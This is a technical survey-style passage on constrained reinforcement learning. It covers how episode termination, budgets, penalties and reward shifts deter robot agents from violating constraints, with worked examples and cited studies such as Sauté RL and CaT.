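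*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) studies episodes that end when the total cost exceeds a budget, as when a robot runs out of energy. It uses two small examples to show why methods that limit only the average cost fail in this setting.

In one example, the agent has a budget of 0.5 and two actions. The steady action costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. The risky action costs either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and leads to a reward of 0.8. Both cost 0.5 on average, so a method that limits only the average cost picks the risky action for its higher reward. But half the time this action exceeds the budget, and the episode ends before the agent collects the reward. Its average reward is therefore 0.4, less than the steady action's 0.5.

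The other example shows why the agent has to know how much of its budget remains. An unavoidable opening action costs either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The agent then chooses between an action that costs nothing and earns 0.5 and an action that costs 0.5 and earns 1. The example works with a budget of 1, but not with the budget of 0.5 that Chen and colleagues set, because an opening cost of 1 would then end the episode before the agent has a choice. With a budget of 1, an agent that knows the opening cost takes the 0.5-cost action after a 0 and the zero-cost action after a 1, which earns (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 on average. An agent that doesn't know the opening cost earns 0.5 on average, whether it always picks the same action or picks at random.

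The remedy is to let the agent observe the running total or, equivalently, the remaining budget. With a floor on the running sum of penalised rewards, the agent needs to see that sum. This multiplies the number of states. A budget of 4 gives the robot five versions of each position, from 4 steps left to 0, and ten separate budgets of that size would give almost 10 million. But the agent doesn't have to learn each version from scratch. Chen and colleagues use the fact that each step reduces the remaining budget by the step's cost, which doesn't depend on how much budget is left. What the robot learns about the area with 4 steps left therefore also applies with 1 step left. The amount of experience needed grows slowly, although the computation still grows exponentially with the number of budgets.

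### Sauté RL and softer versions

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply this idea to modern learning algorithms. The agent observes its remaining budget z, which starts at d. With a discount factor γ for the costs, the update after each step is

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ

The agent receives its normal reward while z is at least zero, and a fixed penalty of n on every step when z is negative. The method changes only the environment, so a designer can combine it with almost any learning algorithm.

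The theory sets n to infinity, which gives the same guarantee as the infinite penalties discussed earlier, but n has to be finite in practice. Sootla and colleagues prove only that the best achievable values approach those of the infinite case as n grows.

Sootla and colleagues trained agents with five random seeds and evaluated most of them on 100 runs. In a task where the agent swings up a pendulum, no run went over the budget, while some runs did with methods that limit the average cost. In Safety Gym, which is more complicated, a few runs went over. On a double pendulum, increasing n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with excessive costs, but some of these runs reappeared when n was 10,000 or 100,000. They attribute this to numerical problems, since the task costs were between 0 and 1.

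They also tested what happens when the agent can't see its budget but is still penalized for exceeding it. On the double pendulum, the agent became too cautious, leaving much of the budget unused and doing considerably worse at the task. On the pendulum swing-up, hiding the budget made little difference. All runs started from nearly the same position, so agents had used similar amounts of budget by any given time. A designer who tests only on a task like this could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't need to see its budget.

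An agent that sees its budget can also adapt to a new one. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than agents trained only with a budget of 60. The warehouse manager could then change the limit without retraining the robot.

Sauté RL doesn't end the episode when the budget runs out, so nothing caps the total cost. Sootla and colleagues say that it doesn't address violations during training. A designer could show the agent its remaining budget, as Sauté RL does, and also end the episode when the budget goes below zero, which would cap the total cost.

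A milder option is a finite penalty that applies only to episodes over the limit. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, compare it with Sauté RL and an ordinary penalty in an example with a cost limit of 4. Two routes earn 8 and cost 5, and a third earns 3 and costs 3. An ordinary penalty makes the compliant route better only when λ is above 2.5, because it penalizes that route's cost too. If the penalty applies only to the routes over the limit, any λ above 1 is enough.

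Jiang and colleagues call Sauté RL's policy too conservative because it always takes the compliant route and earns 3, while the other two methods earn 4 on average. But they required those two methods to take each route at least 10% of the time. The extra reward comes entirely from the 20% of episodes that exceed the limit. Those episodes are acceptable if the limit applies to the average, but not if it applies to every episode.

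*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one for tasks that never end. The method tracks how far the agent is over its limit and assigns a total penalty to that excess. This total is zero at or below the limit, rises slowly at first, and then rises linearly. On each step, the method subtracts any increase in the total from the agent's reward and adds back any decrease. The net amount subtracted is therefore the total penalty for the final excess, and an agent that goes over the limit can recover the lost reward by complying later.

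Yu and colleagues prove that with this scheme the total excess after T steps grows at most roughly in proportion to √T. The average excess per step goes to zero, but the total has no fixed cap. Ending the episode would cap it, but that isn't possible in a task that has to run without resets.

### Budgets that hold at every moment

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the strict version of a budget. An anytime constraint requires the running cost to stay within the budget B at every step, with probability one:

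P(c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every k) = 1

If costs can't be negative, this is the same as limiting the final total of every episode, because the total never falls. The two differ when costs can be negative. A car's fuel use is a cost, and refuelling is a negative cost. A car that runs dry halfway can't use the fuel it would have bought later, even if its total for the whole journey is within the limit. (*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "anytime" differently, for methods whose expected cost stays within the limit at every iteration of training, with a chosen level of confidence.)

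McMahan and Zhu show that policies that ignore the costs so far can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even with a single state, two actions and two steps. Their solution is again to add the running cost to the state. They also restrict the agent to actions whose largest possible cost still fits in the budget. For example, a robot may cut a corner where its wheels might slip only if it has at least one step left in its budget. Blocking violations beforehand prevents any overshoot, but the system has to know the possible costs of each action.

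An action that fits the budget now can still make it impossible to stay within the budget later. With one step of its budget left, the robot might drive down an aisle that it can leave only by spending two steps in the marked area. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore allows an action only if the lowest expected cost from then on, including the action itself, fits in the remaining budget. When actions have random results, this guarantees only that the expected cost stays within the limit.

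Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. McMahan and Zhu prove this with the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. On each step, the agent takes an item or leaves it. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the bag's capacity is the budget, so the best policy solves the knapsack problem, which is known to be NP-hard. With two or more constraints, finding even one policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard, whatever its reward.

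These results describe the worst case, and the warehouse robot's problem is much easier. The method's running time depends on how many different cumulative costs can occur. Since the robot's costs are whole numbers, a 100-step episode has at most 101 different totals. When costs have many decimal places, the number of totals can double with every step. In McMahan and Zhu's knapsack tests, an exact solution for 15 steps took about a minute.

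Rounding makes such problems manageable. If an episode has H steps and the agent rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, the rounding errors add up to less than ε. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best compliant one and exceeds the budget B by at most ε. With a 10% tolerance, the computation took about 2 seconds for 100 steps. A designer who can't accept any excess can give the algorithm a budget of B − ε, but the reward may then drop sharply.

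Chen and colleagues give an example of such a drop. An agent with a remaining budget of b has three actions, which cost b − ε, b and b + ε and earn rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively. However small ε is, reducing the budget by ε lowers the best achievable reward from 0.5 to 0, and increasing it by ε raises that reward to 1.

The follow-up paper *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) avoids the trade-off for a single constraint. Its algorithm computes the lowest cost of reaching each level of reward, then picks the highest level whose cost is within the budget. It rounds the rewards but not the costs, so the policy stays within the budget and gives up only a little reward. With two or more anytime constraints, even finding an approximate solution remains computationally intractable in the worst case.

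If a budget covers the whole episode, the agent can use all of it at once. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) prevents this by requiring the total cost after t rounds to stay below a fixed rate times t. At a rate of 0.05 per step, the robot would have to spend about 20 steps outside the area for each step inside it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* instead sets a cost limit for each action, based on the remaining budget, the time left and the current situation.

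All of these methods build the budget into the choice of actions, which a stop alone doesn't do. McMahan and Zhu point out that in models like the one by Chen and colleagues, the agent keeps the reward it earned before the stop, so it can gain by going over the budget. The stop still bounds the cost of each episode, but whether the agent tries to stay within the budget depends on what it loses when the episode ends.

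### When the agent doesn't know the stopping rule

Sometimes the agent can't see the running total because a person keeps it. A passenger in a self-driving car may put up with some bad driving and then switch the car to manual. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this as an observer who adds up costs that the agent never sees. At each step, the observer ends the episode with probability

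1 / (1 + e^−(C − b))

where C is the total cost so far and b is a measure of the observer's patience. With b = 10 and a cost of 1 per violation, the chance of a stop is 50% per step after 10 violations and 88% after 12. A clean episode of 100 steps still has about a 0.5% chance of ending early. Since the probability never reaches 1, no fixed total is certain to end the episode, and the bounds for a fixed floor don't apply.

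The agent has to infer the costs from when stops occur and when they don't, since a step without a stop suggests that the total is still low. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated cost of an action shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried it. Learning is slow when a stop is almost certain or almost impossible, because one more violation then barely changes its probability. The agent adds its estimate of the total to its observations, and gives less weight to future rewards as the estimated risk of a stop rises.

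One test used a driving game where the observer disliked the car collecting coins. The agent scored 8.7 on average, compared with 5.3 for one that ignored the stops and 5.9 for one that received a fixed penalty for each stop. An agent with a memory of past observations could in principle have worked out the total, but it scored only 3.4. In another test, the stops came from a model trained on 512 examples in which five people had ended a drive because of "continual discomfort". There the agent scored 8.3, compared with 4.9 for the one that ignored the stops, 7.4 for the one that received a fixed penalty, and 5.0 for the one with memory.

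These scores measure reward rather than compliance. The agent estimates the costs only to predict how long the episode will last, so it learns what the observer tolerates, which may be more than the observer would like. In the driving game, the observer also considered only the last 30 decisions, so an agent could keep its risk of being stopped low by spreading out its violations.

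## Making a stop worse for the agent than complying

A stop deters the agent only if the stop value, which is all the reward the agent receives at and after the stop, is lower than the return it could have got by complying. If the stop value is higher, the best policy is to break the constraint on purpose.

### Ending the episode on purpose

Suppose the warehouse manager wants the robot to hurry and subtracts 1 from every task reward, so that each step earns between −1 and 0. A compliant episode that used to return 60 now returns −40. If the robot drives into the marked area on its first step, it loses at most 1 for the step and 5 for the penalty, and the episode ends with a return of at least −6, so the robot does much better by breaking the constraint. The subtraction makes a difference only because a stop shortens the episode, and shorter episodes lose less. Without a stop, every policy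 would lose the same 100 over 100 steps.

Traue, Book and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control*, warn about this in a simulator for training motor controllers. An episode ends when a quantity such as the current exceeds the motor's safety limit. One available reward is the negative tracking error, scaled to lie between −1 and 0, and an agent trained on it may exceed the limit just to end the episode. The toolbox offers a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) at the stop, or 100 at γ = 0.99, which matches the discounted total of receiving −1 on every step forever. Users can also add 1 to every reward. Traue and colleagues then consider a stop value of 0 sufficient, because no step can give a reward below 0.

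Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a smaller example, in which the agent loses 1 point of reward at each step. It can reach a goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one, and both end the episode. If entering the unsafe state has only the usual penalty of 1, the agent chooses it, because it loses 1 in total instead of 2. The penalty for entering the unsafe state has to exceed 2 before the agent prefers the goal. It has to be larger still if the agent can get stuck on the way to the goal, because entering the unsafe state then lets it avoid further losses.

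The sign of the reward can also hide errors in the training code. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of test tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate demonstrations, includes two tasks that differ only in this sign. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The reward for every step is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should avoid the third state in the first task and go straight to it in the second. Many imitation-learning programs wrongly give terminal states a value of zero. This biases the agent towards long or short episodes, so a program with this error can still score well on a task where that bias is correct.

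Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, found that combining early stops with negative rewards creates a false optimum, where the agent ends the episode to avoid further losses. They suggest using positive rewards with early stops, for example by replacing a squared error x² with the reward e^(−x²), which is always positive and reaches 1 when the error is zero.

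### How high the minimum reward must be

With positive rewards, the agent no longer gains from the stop itself, but it may still gain from what it does just before the stop. For example, the robot might earn 1 per step on a route that ends in the marked area, when its only compliant option is to earn 0 while waiting for a door to open. A stop worth 0 doesn't deter it from that route.

Suppose the task never ends and the designer adds k to every reward before the stop, while the stop value remains 0. An agent heading for a violation can earn the highest reward for H steps and nothing afterwards, so its discounted return is at most

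(r_max + k)(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)

An agent that complies earns at least r_min + k on every step, which adds up to at least

(r_min + k)/(1 − γ)

The compliant return is higher whenever

k > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

If the environment ends the episode on the robot's first step inside the area and the robot keeps that step's task reward, H is 1. If the robot becomes unable to brake in time nine steps before that step, H is 10.

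Instead of raising the rewards, the designer can penalize the agent by k on every step after the stop. The agent then receives k less on every step than under the first scheme, both before and after the stop, so every policy loses the same k/(1 − γ) and the ranking of policies doesn't change. A single penalty of k/(1 − γ) at the stop has the same effect, because it equals the discounted sum of the later penalties.

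For task rewards between 0 and 1, the amounts must exceed the following:

| H | k at γ = 0.99 | One-off charge at γ = 0.99 | k at γ = 0.9 | One-off charge at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 1.01 | 0.111 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 50 | 0.653 | 65.3 | 193 | 1,930 |

At γ = 0.99, the one-time penalty has to be roughly 1 for each step before the stop, because the agent can gain at most 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, a penalty 50 steps away is discounted to almost nothing when the agent decides, so it has to be very large.

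*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) proves the same condition for a penalty on every step after a violation. In the paper, H is the longest possible delay between a violation becoming unavoidable and happening. Strictly, H should be one larger, because the agent also collects a reward on the step that makes the violation unavoidable. For a delay of 10 steps, this raises k from 0.106 to 0.117.

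The condition also shows that the motor toolbox's penalty of 100 can be slightly too low. This penalty makes stopping immediately no better than the worst compliant behaviour, but it does not account for the rewards the agent can get before the stop. With rewards between −1 and 0 and H = 10, the penalty has to exceed 110.6.

These figures assume the worst case, in which a violating agent earns the maximum reward and a compliant one earns the minimum. If the robot can always earn 0.6 per step by complying, a stop worth 0 deters it at γ = 0.99 unless it can earn 1 per step for at least 92 steps before the stop. Massiani and colleagues give a formula that accounts for what the agent can earn by complying. It takes the best return available without failing from each state where failure is still avoidable, and uses the lowest of these. If the designer knows only r_min, that return could be as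 low as r_min/(1 − γ), and the formula then reduces to the condition above, apart from a one-step difference in when the penalty applies.

In one of their examples, a robot stands at the edge of a shelf. It loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, which takes 5 units, and loses nothing after that. If it goes over the edge, it gains 1 per unit of time while falling, which takes 1 unit, and then receives a penalty for hitting the ground. Without discounting, the penalty has to exceed 6, because the robot avoids a loss of 5 and gains 1 by falling. Discounting can lower or raise this threshold. In their formula, a reward received τ units of time later has about 37% of its original weight. At τ = 2, the penalty needed is about 4.3, because discounting shrinks the loss from crossing the shelf. At τ = 0.25, it is about 27, because discounting shrinks the penalty even more than that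 loss.

### Side effects of raising the reward

If the environment compares the reward with a floor, adding k to the reward also moves it away from the floor, so a per-step floor has to rise by k. If the floor applies to a running sum of rewards, the extra reward builds up on every step and allows more violations later in the episode. The simplest solution is to compare the original reward with the floor and add k only to the reward the agent learns from.

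Raising the reward can also encourage delay if the episode has a successful ending. Suppose the episode ends when the robot delivers its last parcel. With k = 0.106, the robot gives up 5.3 in extra reward by finishing 50 steps early, so it may gain by driving around with the parcel instead of delivering it. Raising the reward is equivalent to penalizing a stop only if nothing else ends the episode. Otherwise, the designer should penalize only the violation.

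Standard simulated walking tasks often already raise the reward with an "alive bonus" for each step before the robot falls. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus so that the task reward wouldn't already favour safety. Their agent learned a model of its environment, used it to predict 10 steps ahead, and recalculated the penalty from the highest and lowest rewards it had seen.

On four simulated robots, with five seeds each, this agent earned at least as much reward as several safe-learning methods without such a model, with a fraction of the violations. A version with the same kind of model but no charge learned about as quickly but violated the constraints more often. When Thomas and colleagues fixed the charge by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning. Their proof for learned models assumes that the agent judges each action by the worst outcome possible under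 the model. In the experiments they used the average prediction instead, which worked better, probably because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

### Violations that happen by chance

The condition above assumes that a violating policy is certain to reach the stop. If the violation is only a risk, the agent compares its gain with the loss from the stop multiplied by a small probability, as it does with an ordinary penalty.

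In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments. They call an action unsafe if the chance of an eventual violation is at least p, and assume that such an action has at least probability q of leading to a violation within H steps. Their formula for the penalty divides by qγᴴ − p, which must be positive. But they note that q can't exceed p, so qγᴴ − p is always negative and no penalty meets the condition.

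The formula works if there is a gap between how often safe and unsafe actions lead to a violation. Suppose safe actions lead to one at most 0.1% of the time, and unsafe actions lead to one within 10 steps at least 1% of the time. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed about 123 per step, or about 12,300 if applied once. When violations were certain, the thresholds were 0.106 and 10.6.

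A random policy causes a similar problem. Many algorithms, including the soft actor-critic method that Thomas and colleagues build on, give the agent a bonus for varying its actions. The best policy then gives every action some probability, no matter how bad it is. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the work of Massiani and colleagues to such agents, and proves that a large enough finite penalty brings the policy within any chosen tolerance of safety. In the simplest case, with two actions, a bonus weight of 1 and a violation that lowers the return by 10, the agent still picks the violation about once in 22,000 steps, or in about one of every 220 episodes of 100 steps.

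In their motor example, Traue and colleagues trained ten agents for 7.5 million steps each, and the agents exceeded the limits about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. The rewards had been shifted to be mostly positive, so a stop value of 0 was supposed to be enough to make a stop worse than complying. Traue and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to run the motor so close to its maximum current that the random noise added for exploration pushed it over. If so, the agents might exceed the limit less often without the noise, but they also had no safety margin.

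### The last steps of an episode

The agent loses less future reward when an episode is stopped later. In a 100-step episode without discounting, a stop removes 99 steps of future reward if it comes on the first step and none if it comes on the last.

Suppose the designer relies on k = 0.106 alone, and H = 1. A violating robot earns at most 1.106 more before the stop, and a compliant one earns at least 0.106 for each remaining step, including the current one, so the condition guarantees deterrence only if at least 11 steps remain. With k = 1, at least 3 steps must remain. No value of k works on the last step, because the robot receives k on that step whether or not it complies.

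A one-off penalty at the stop solves this. If the minimum reward is at least zero, a penalty above H(r_max − r_min) is enough at any point in the episode, because the agent can gain at most r_max − r_min on each of the H steps before the stop, and the rewards it gives up afterwards are non-negative. For the warehouse robot with H = 1, any penalty above 1 works. The usual penalty of λ = 5 on the violating step is already large enough, provided that the agent receives it.

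When the minimum reward is negative, the charge also has to outweigh the negative rewards that the agent avoids by stopping. With rewards between −1 and 0 and H = 1, it must exceed 100 in a 100-step episode and 1,000 in a 1,000-step episode. If the designer first adds 1 to every reward, any charge above 1 is enough in both cases. Raising the minimum reward to zero therefore makes the required charge independent of the episode's length, and the charge still works on the last step.

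The fading is clearer when violations are accidental. Suppose the robot reaches the corner from the earlier example once per episode, and cutting it gains 0.5 with a 1% chance of a slip. A slip incurs the penalty of 5 and ends the episode, so the robot also loses 0.6 for each remaining step. With n steps left after the corner, the expected loss is 0.01 × (5 + 0.6n), which exceeds 0.5 only if n is above 75. The robot avoids the corner if it comes early in the episode but cuts it if it comes later. If the corner comes on the last step, λ has to be above 50 to deter the robot, the same as without a stop.

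### The early-terminated MDP

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, use a stop to turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one. They start with a Markov decision process that has a fixed number of steps and a limit d on total cost, and make three changes:

- The state also records the total cost so far, b, and there is a new end state that the agent can't leave.
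- While b is at most d, actions have their usual results. Once b exceeds d, the agent moves to the end state.
- While b is at most d, the agent receives the usual reward. Once b exceeds d, it receives r_e, a number chosen by the designer.

As with Sauté RL, any standard learning algorithm can then train the agent. According to Proposition 1 in the paper, if r_e is low enough, the best policy in the new problem is also the best in the constrained one.

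The proof divides policies into those that stay within the limit and those that exceed it. A policy that stays within the limit never triggers the stop, so it earns the same return in both problems. A policy that first exceeds the limit on step h earns its rewards up to that step plus r_e. Those rewards have a maximum, so a low enough r_e makes every such policy worse than the best compliant one. For the warehouse robot, any r_e below −100 is low enough.

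Under the definition, the agent receives r_e on every step after it exceeds the limit, but the proof and the published algorithm apply it only once. The proposition holds either way, but the total penalty differs. With 50 steps left, r_e = −1 could mean a loss of 1 or of about 50.

The proof also assumes that the environment and the policy are deterministic. Sun and colleagues state the original limit as an average, but the proof treats it as a limit on every episode. For the robot with two routes and a limit of 1, the best policy under an average limit cuts through the area in 5% of episodes and returns 61 on average. In the early-terminated version with a low r_e, the best policy always goes round and returns 60. *Constrained MDPs can be Solved by Eearly-Termination with Recurrent Models*, a later version of the work, repeats that the two problems have the same optimal values. That holds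 for a limit on every episode, which is usually what a designer wants from a hard constraint, but not for average limits in general.

The stop can also make learning faster, because the agent doesn't have to explore what happens after a violation. Sun and colleagues prove this for deterministic problems in which the agent can't leave the forbidden states once it enters them. They compare the worst-case total reward lost during learning. If 400 out of 1,000 states are forbidden, an agent that has to explore all 1,000 can lose at least 1.66 times as much reward as one whose episodes end at the first forbidden state.

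In their main test, an agent started in the centre of a maze and had 32 steps to reach a target without touching lava. It earned 30 for each step on the target and lost 0.1 on every other step. They set r_e to −10, which is sensible because an agent that never finds the target loses at most 3.2 by wandering, so stepping into the lava is worse. With r_e = 0, that agent would do better to step into the lava. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

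| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination with a memory of recent steps | 10 | 8 |
| TD3, a standard algorithm | 2 | 2 |
| CPO, which limits average cost at each update | 4 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty weight | 3 | 1 |

The difference is large, but the early stop may not explain all of it. The winning method also had a recurrent network that summarised recent steps, and it reused old experience, which CPO and PPO-Lagrangian don't do. Simulated walking gives cleaner evidence. Sun and colleagues trained TD3 on three robots, with and without the recurrent network, and both versions learned to walk only with early stops. But those robots have to stay upright to move forward anyway, so this shows that a stop can speed up learning, not that it can deter an agent from a violation that earns more reward.

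### A budget of zero, and what the agent never sees

Some tasks allowed a limited cost per episode, such as 25 for a simulated robot moving between goals and 50 for a simulated car. Sun and colleagues simplified these tasks by setting the budget to zero and ending the episode at the first cost. In the car task, this gave lower costs and higher rewards than showing the agent its remaining budget and time. The stricter rule is probably easier to learn, since the agent doesn't have to plan how to use a budget. Making r_e more negative reduced costs further but also slightly lowered rewards.

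The simplification fails when the agent has to use some of its budget to complete the task. In the paper's counterexample, the agent starts inside a rectangle with a forbidden border, and its budget allows it to cross the border once. If the episode ends at the border, the agent never learns what to do outside. The warehouse robot would have the same problem if its only route to a loading dock went through the marked area.

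Stopping episodes early limits what the agent sees, even when it never needs to break the constraint. In a test with lava around the starting point, an agent that moved at random visited only a small part of the map, because most of its episodes ended at the lava. Sun and colleagues added the recurrent network to help the agent generalise to places it had rarely visited. When every episode started in the same place, an agent with this network learned much better than one without it. A designer with a simulator can also start episodes in different places, so the agent doesn't have to get past the lava to see the rest of the map.

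Seeing fewer states can also help the agent learn. *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for training animated characters, ends the episode when the character's torso or head touches the ground, and gives it zero reward for the remaining time. Without these stops, most of the early training data would show characters struggling on the ground, and the network would spend much of its capacity on modeling those struggles. Whether narrow coverage is a problem therefore depends on whether the agent needs to know about the states beyond the stop.

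### Clipping the reward at zero

Clipping rewards at zero removes the incentive to end an episode just to avoid negative rewards. LeggedGym-Ex, a code library for training legged robots, has an option for this in *legged_robot.py*. The code sums the rewards and penalties for each step and, if the option is on, replaces a negative total with zero.

Once the total reaches zero, further violations don't lower it. Suppose the warehouse robot's cost is the number of people within a metre of it, with λ = 5. On a step with a task reward of 1, passing close to one person gives a total of −4, and passing close to six gives −29. Clipping raises both to zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer passing one person to passing six, and raising λ doesn't help.

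Clipping can also make a violation increase the robot's total reward. Without clipping, the short cut that spends 3 steps in the marked area and earns 12 extra reward has a penalty of 15 at λ = 5, so the robot avoids it. With clipping, the robot can lose only the task reward it would have earned on those 3 steps, which is at most 3, so it gains at least 9 from the short cut whatever the value of λ.

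Raising the minimum reward by adding a constant avoids this problem because it preserves the differences between rewards, while clipping at zero erases the differences between negative rewards. If the designer uses clipping, stopping the episode at the first violation prevents the robot from committing more violations without further penalty. But clipping also removes the one-off penalty on the violating step, which deterred the robot near the end of the episode, so the designer has to add that penalty after clipping.

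LeggedGym-Ex adds its termination penalty after clipping, but the example settings in its documentation set the penalty's weight to zero, so users have to choose a weight themselves. The code also multiplies the weights by the length of a time step. At 50 steps per second, a weight of −100 produces a penalty of only 2 if the termination term has a value of 1.

A robot in LeggedGym-Ex can also stay in a failed state for a while before the episode ends, so that a brief disturbance doesn't cause a stop. These extra steps count towards H. At 50 steps per second, a delay of half a second adds 25 steps, and with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, k must exceed 0.286 for H = 25 alone. Clipping makes the delay more of a problem, because the robot can violate the constraint further during those steps without losing more than its task reward.

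### How the training code records a stop

A stop deters the agent only if the learning algorithm treats the later rewards as lost. Training code usually distinguishes termination, after which the agent earns nothing more, from truncation, which cuts the episode short but still counts the estimated future reward. Truncation is appropriate for a time limit on a task that would otherwise continue. If the code records a violation as a truncation, the agent learns as if the episode had continued, so the stop doesn't deter it.

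*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tunes an existing policy while an expert watches and presses an emergency stop when necessary. In one experiment, each stop counted as a termination and the additional reward for fine-tuning was always zero, so stops carried no explicit penalty. The agent still learned to avoid them, because each one cut off the reward for staying close to the original policy. But it did so at the expense of everything else, and its success rate collapsed. The paper therefore records stops as truncations and discourages them with a separate reward, so the designer can choose how strong the deterrent is.

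## Tightening the floor until the constraint is effectively hard

A constraint is effectively hard if the first violation ends the episode and the trained agent rarely commits one. The environment can guarantee the first condition, for example by ending the episode when the running sum of penalties falls below a floor of 0. How rare violations become depends on how much reward the agent loses when an episode ends early and on how well training works.

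### How rare stops become

Suppose the agent pays a one-off charge of K at every stop. Let R be the average task reward of the best policy under this rule, p the probability that one of its episodes ends in a stop, and R_c the average task reward of a policy that never breaks the constraint. The best policy does at least as well as the compliant one, so R − Kp ≥ R_c, and therefore

p ≤ (R − R_c)/K

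If the robot earns 60 by complying and can never earn more than 100, it can gain at most 40 by breaking the constraint. With K = 4,000, the robot causes a stop in at most 1% of episodes, and with K = 40,000, in at most 0.1%. Jiang and colleagues' formula for λ rests on the same argument. Here each episode contains at most one violating step, so p is also the average cost per episode.

The actual rate is often much lower, because few violations bring an extra 40 in reward. Suppose the robot can gain 0.5 by cutting a corner on its last step. If it slips 1% of the time, the expected penalty at K = 4,000 is 40, so it takes the longer route. If it slips once in 10,000 times, the expected penalty is 0.4, so it cuts the corner and causes a stop in 0.01% of episodes. Replacing 40 with the actual gain of 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.0125%.

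The bound assumes that a compliant policy exists. If even the safest policy causes a stop with probability p₀ and earns R₀, the same algebra gives p ≤ p₀ + (R − R₀)/K, and no penalty K, however large, brings this bound below p₀.

The bound also assumes that training finds the best policy. If the trained policy's return, after charges, falls short of the best by ε, the bound becomes (R − R_c + ε)/K, where R is now the trained policy's task reward. A robot that still causes a stop in half its episodes at K = 4,000 loses 2,000 per episode to charges, so ε is close to 2,000 and the bound guarantees almost nothing. Raising K makes stops rarer only if the agent can still learn with the larger charge.

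### Why training can't start with the tightest floor

An untrained agent acts roughly at random. If the robot enters the marked area on 10% of its early steps and the first violation ends the episode, an episode lasts about 10 steps on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 gets through 100 steps. The robot therefore sees very little of the work that would make complying worthwhile. Extra constraints make this worse. With 60 limits, each broken independently on 5% of steps, about 95% of steps break at least one.

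The usual remedy is to start loose and tighten during training. With λ = 5, a floor of −95 on the running sum of penalties stops the robot on its twentieth step inside the area. Floors of −45, −20 and 0 stop it on the tenth, fifth and first. The designer can also raise K in stages, or end the episode after only a fraction of violations at first, such as 5%, and increase that fraction later.

Each change gives the agent a slightly different problem, and its value estimates take time to adjust, so the schedule should reach its final setting well before training ends. A schedule based on training time can tighten before the agent is ready. The designer could instead wait until the rate of stops falls below some threshold, but an agent that never reaches the threshold would never train under the final floor. The schedules in the studies below are all based on training time.

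### Scaling the reward down instead of cutting it off

*CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, introduced a graded form of stopping. Each step has a termination probability δ that grows with the size of the violation:

δ = maxᵢ pᵢ · min(cᵢ/mᵢ, 1)

Here cᵢ is the amount by which the step exceeds limit i, or zero if it doesn't. The scale mᵢ is a running average of the largest violation of that limit in each recent batch of experience, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability that the limit can cause. The reward for that step and every later step is multiplied by 1 − δ. On average, this is the same as ending the episode with probability δ, but every violation scales down the reward, whereas random termination would penalize only some of them.

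*CaT* adds this to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with a few lines of code. After collecting a batch of experience, the program calculates δ for each step and multiplies the step's reward by 1 − δ. It then uses δ in place of the 0 or 1 that normally marks whether the episode has ended, and runs the usual update.

Suppose the warehouse robot's cost is its distance past the tape, with m = 50 cm and p = 0.25. At 10 cm past the tape, δ is 0.05, and after 20 such steps the robot keeps 36% of its later reward. At 5 cm, δ is 0.025, so the robot can learn that moving back towards the tape is an improvement. If any violation removed all reward, both positions would be worth zero, and the robot would not learn to prefer either.

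The scale m also tightens the constraint automatically. If the largest violations shrink from 50 cm to 10 cm, the δ for being 10 cm past the tape rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

In *CaT*, p is 1.0 for hard constraints and rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for soft ones. The hard constraints forbid collisions of the robot's knees or body and limit the force on its feet. The soft ones include limits on joint torque and speed, and rules about walking style.

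Even when p is 1.0, a violation doesn't always end all later reward. A collision recorded as yes or no gives δ = 1, but if the force on a foot exceeds its limit by 10 newtons while m is 40 newtons, δ is only 0.25. A small violation of a hard constraint therefore gets a low δ until the large violations have disappeared.

### What graded stops achieved on a walking robot

The experiments applied more than 60 constraint terms to Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 joints. The first comparison was in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs per method. It measured the reward for following speed commands and the share of time any joint exceeded its torque limit of 3 newton metres.

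| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Graded termination | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, a penalty-based method | 593.2 | 8% |
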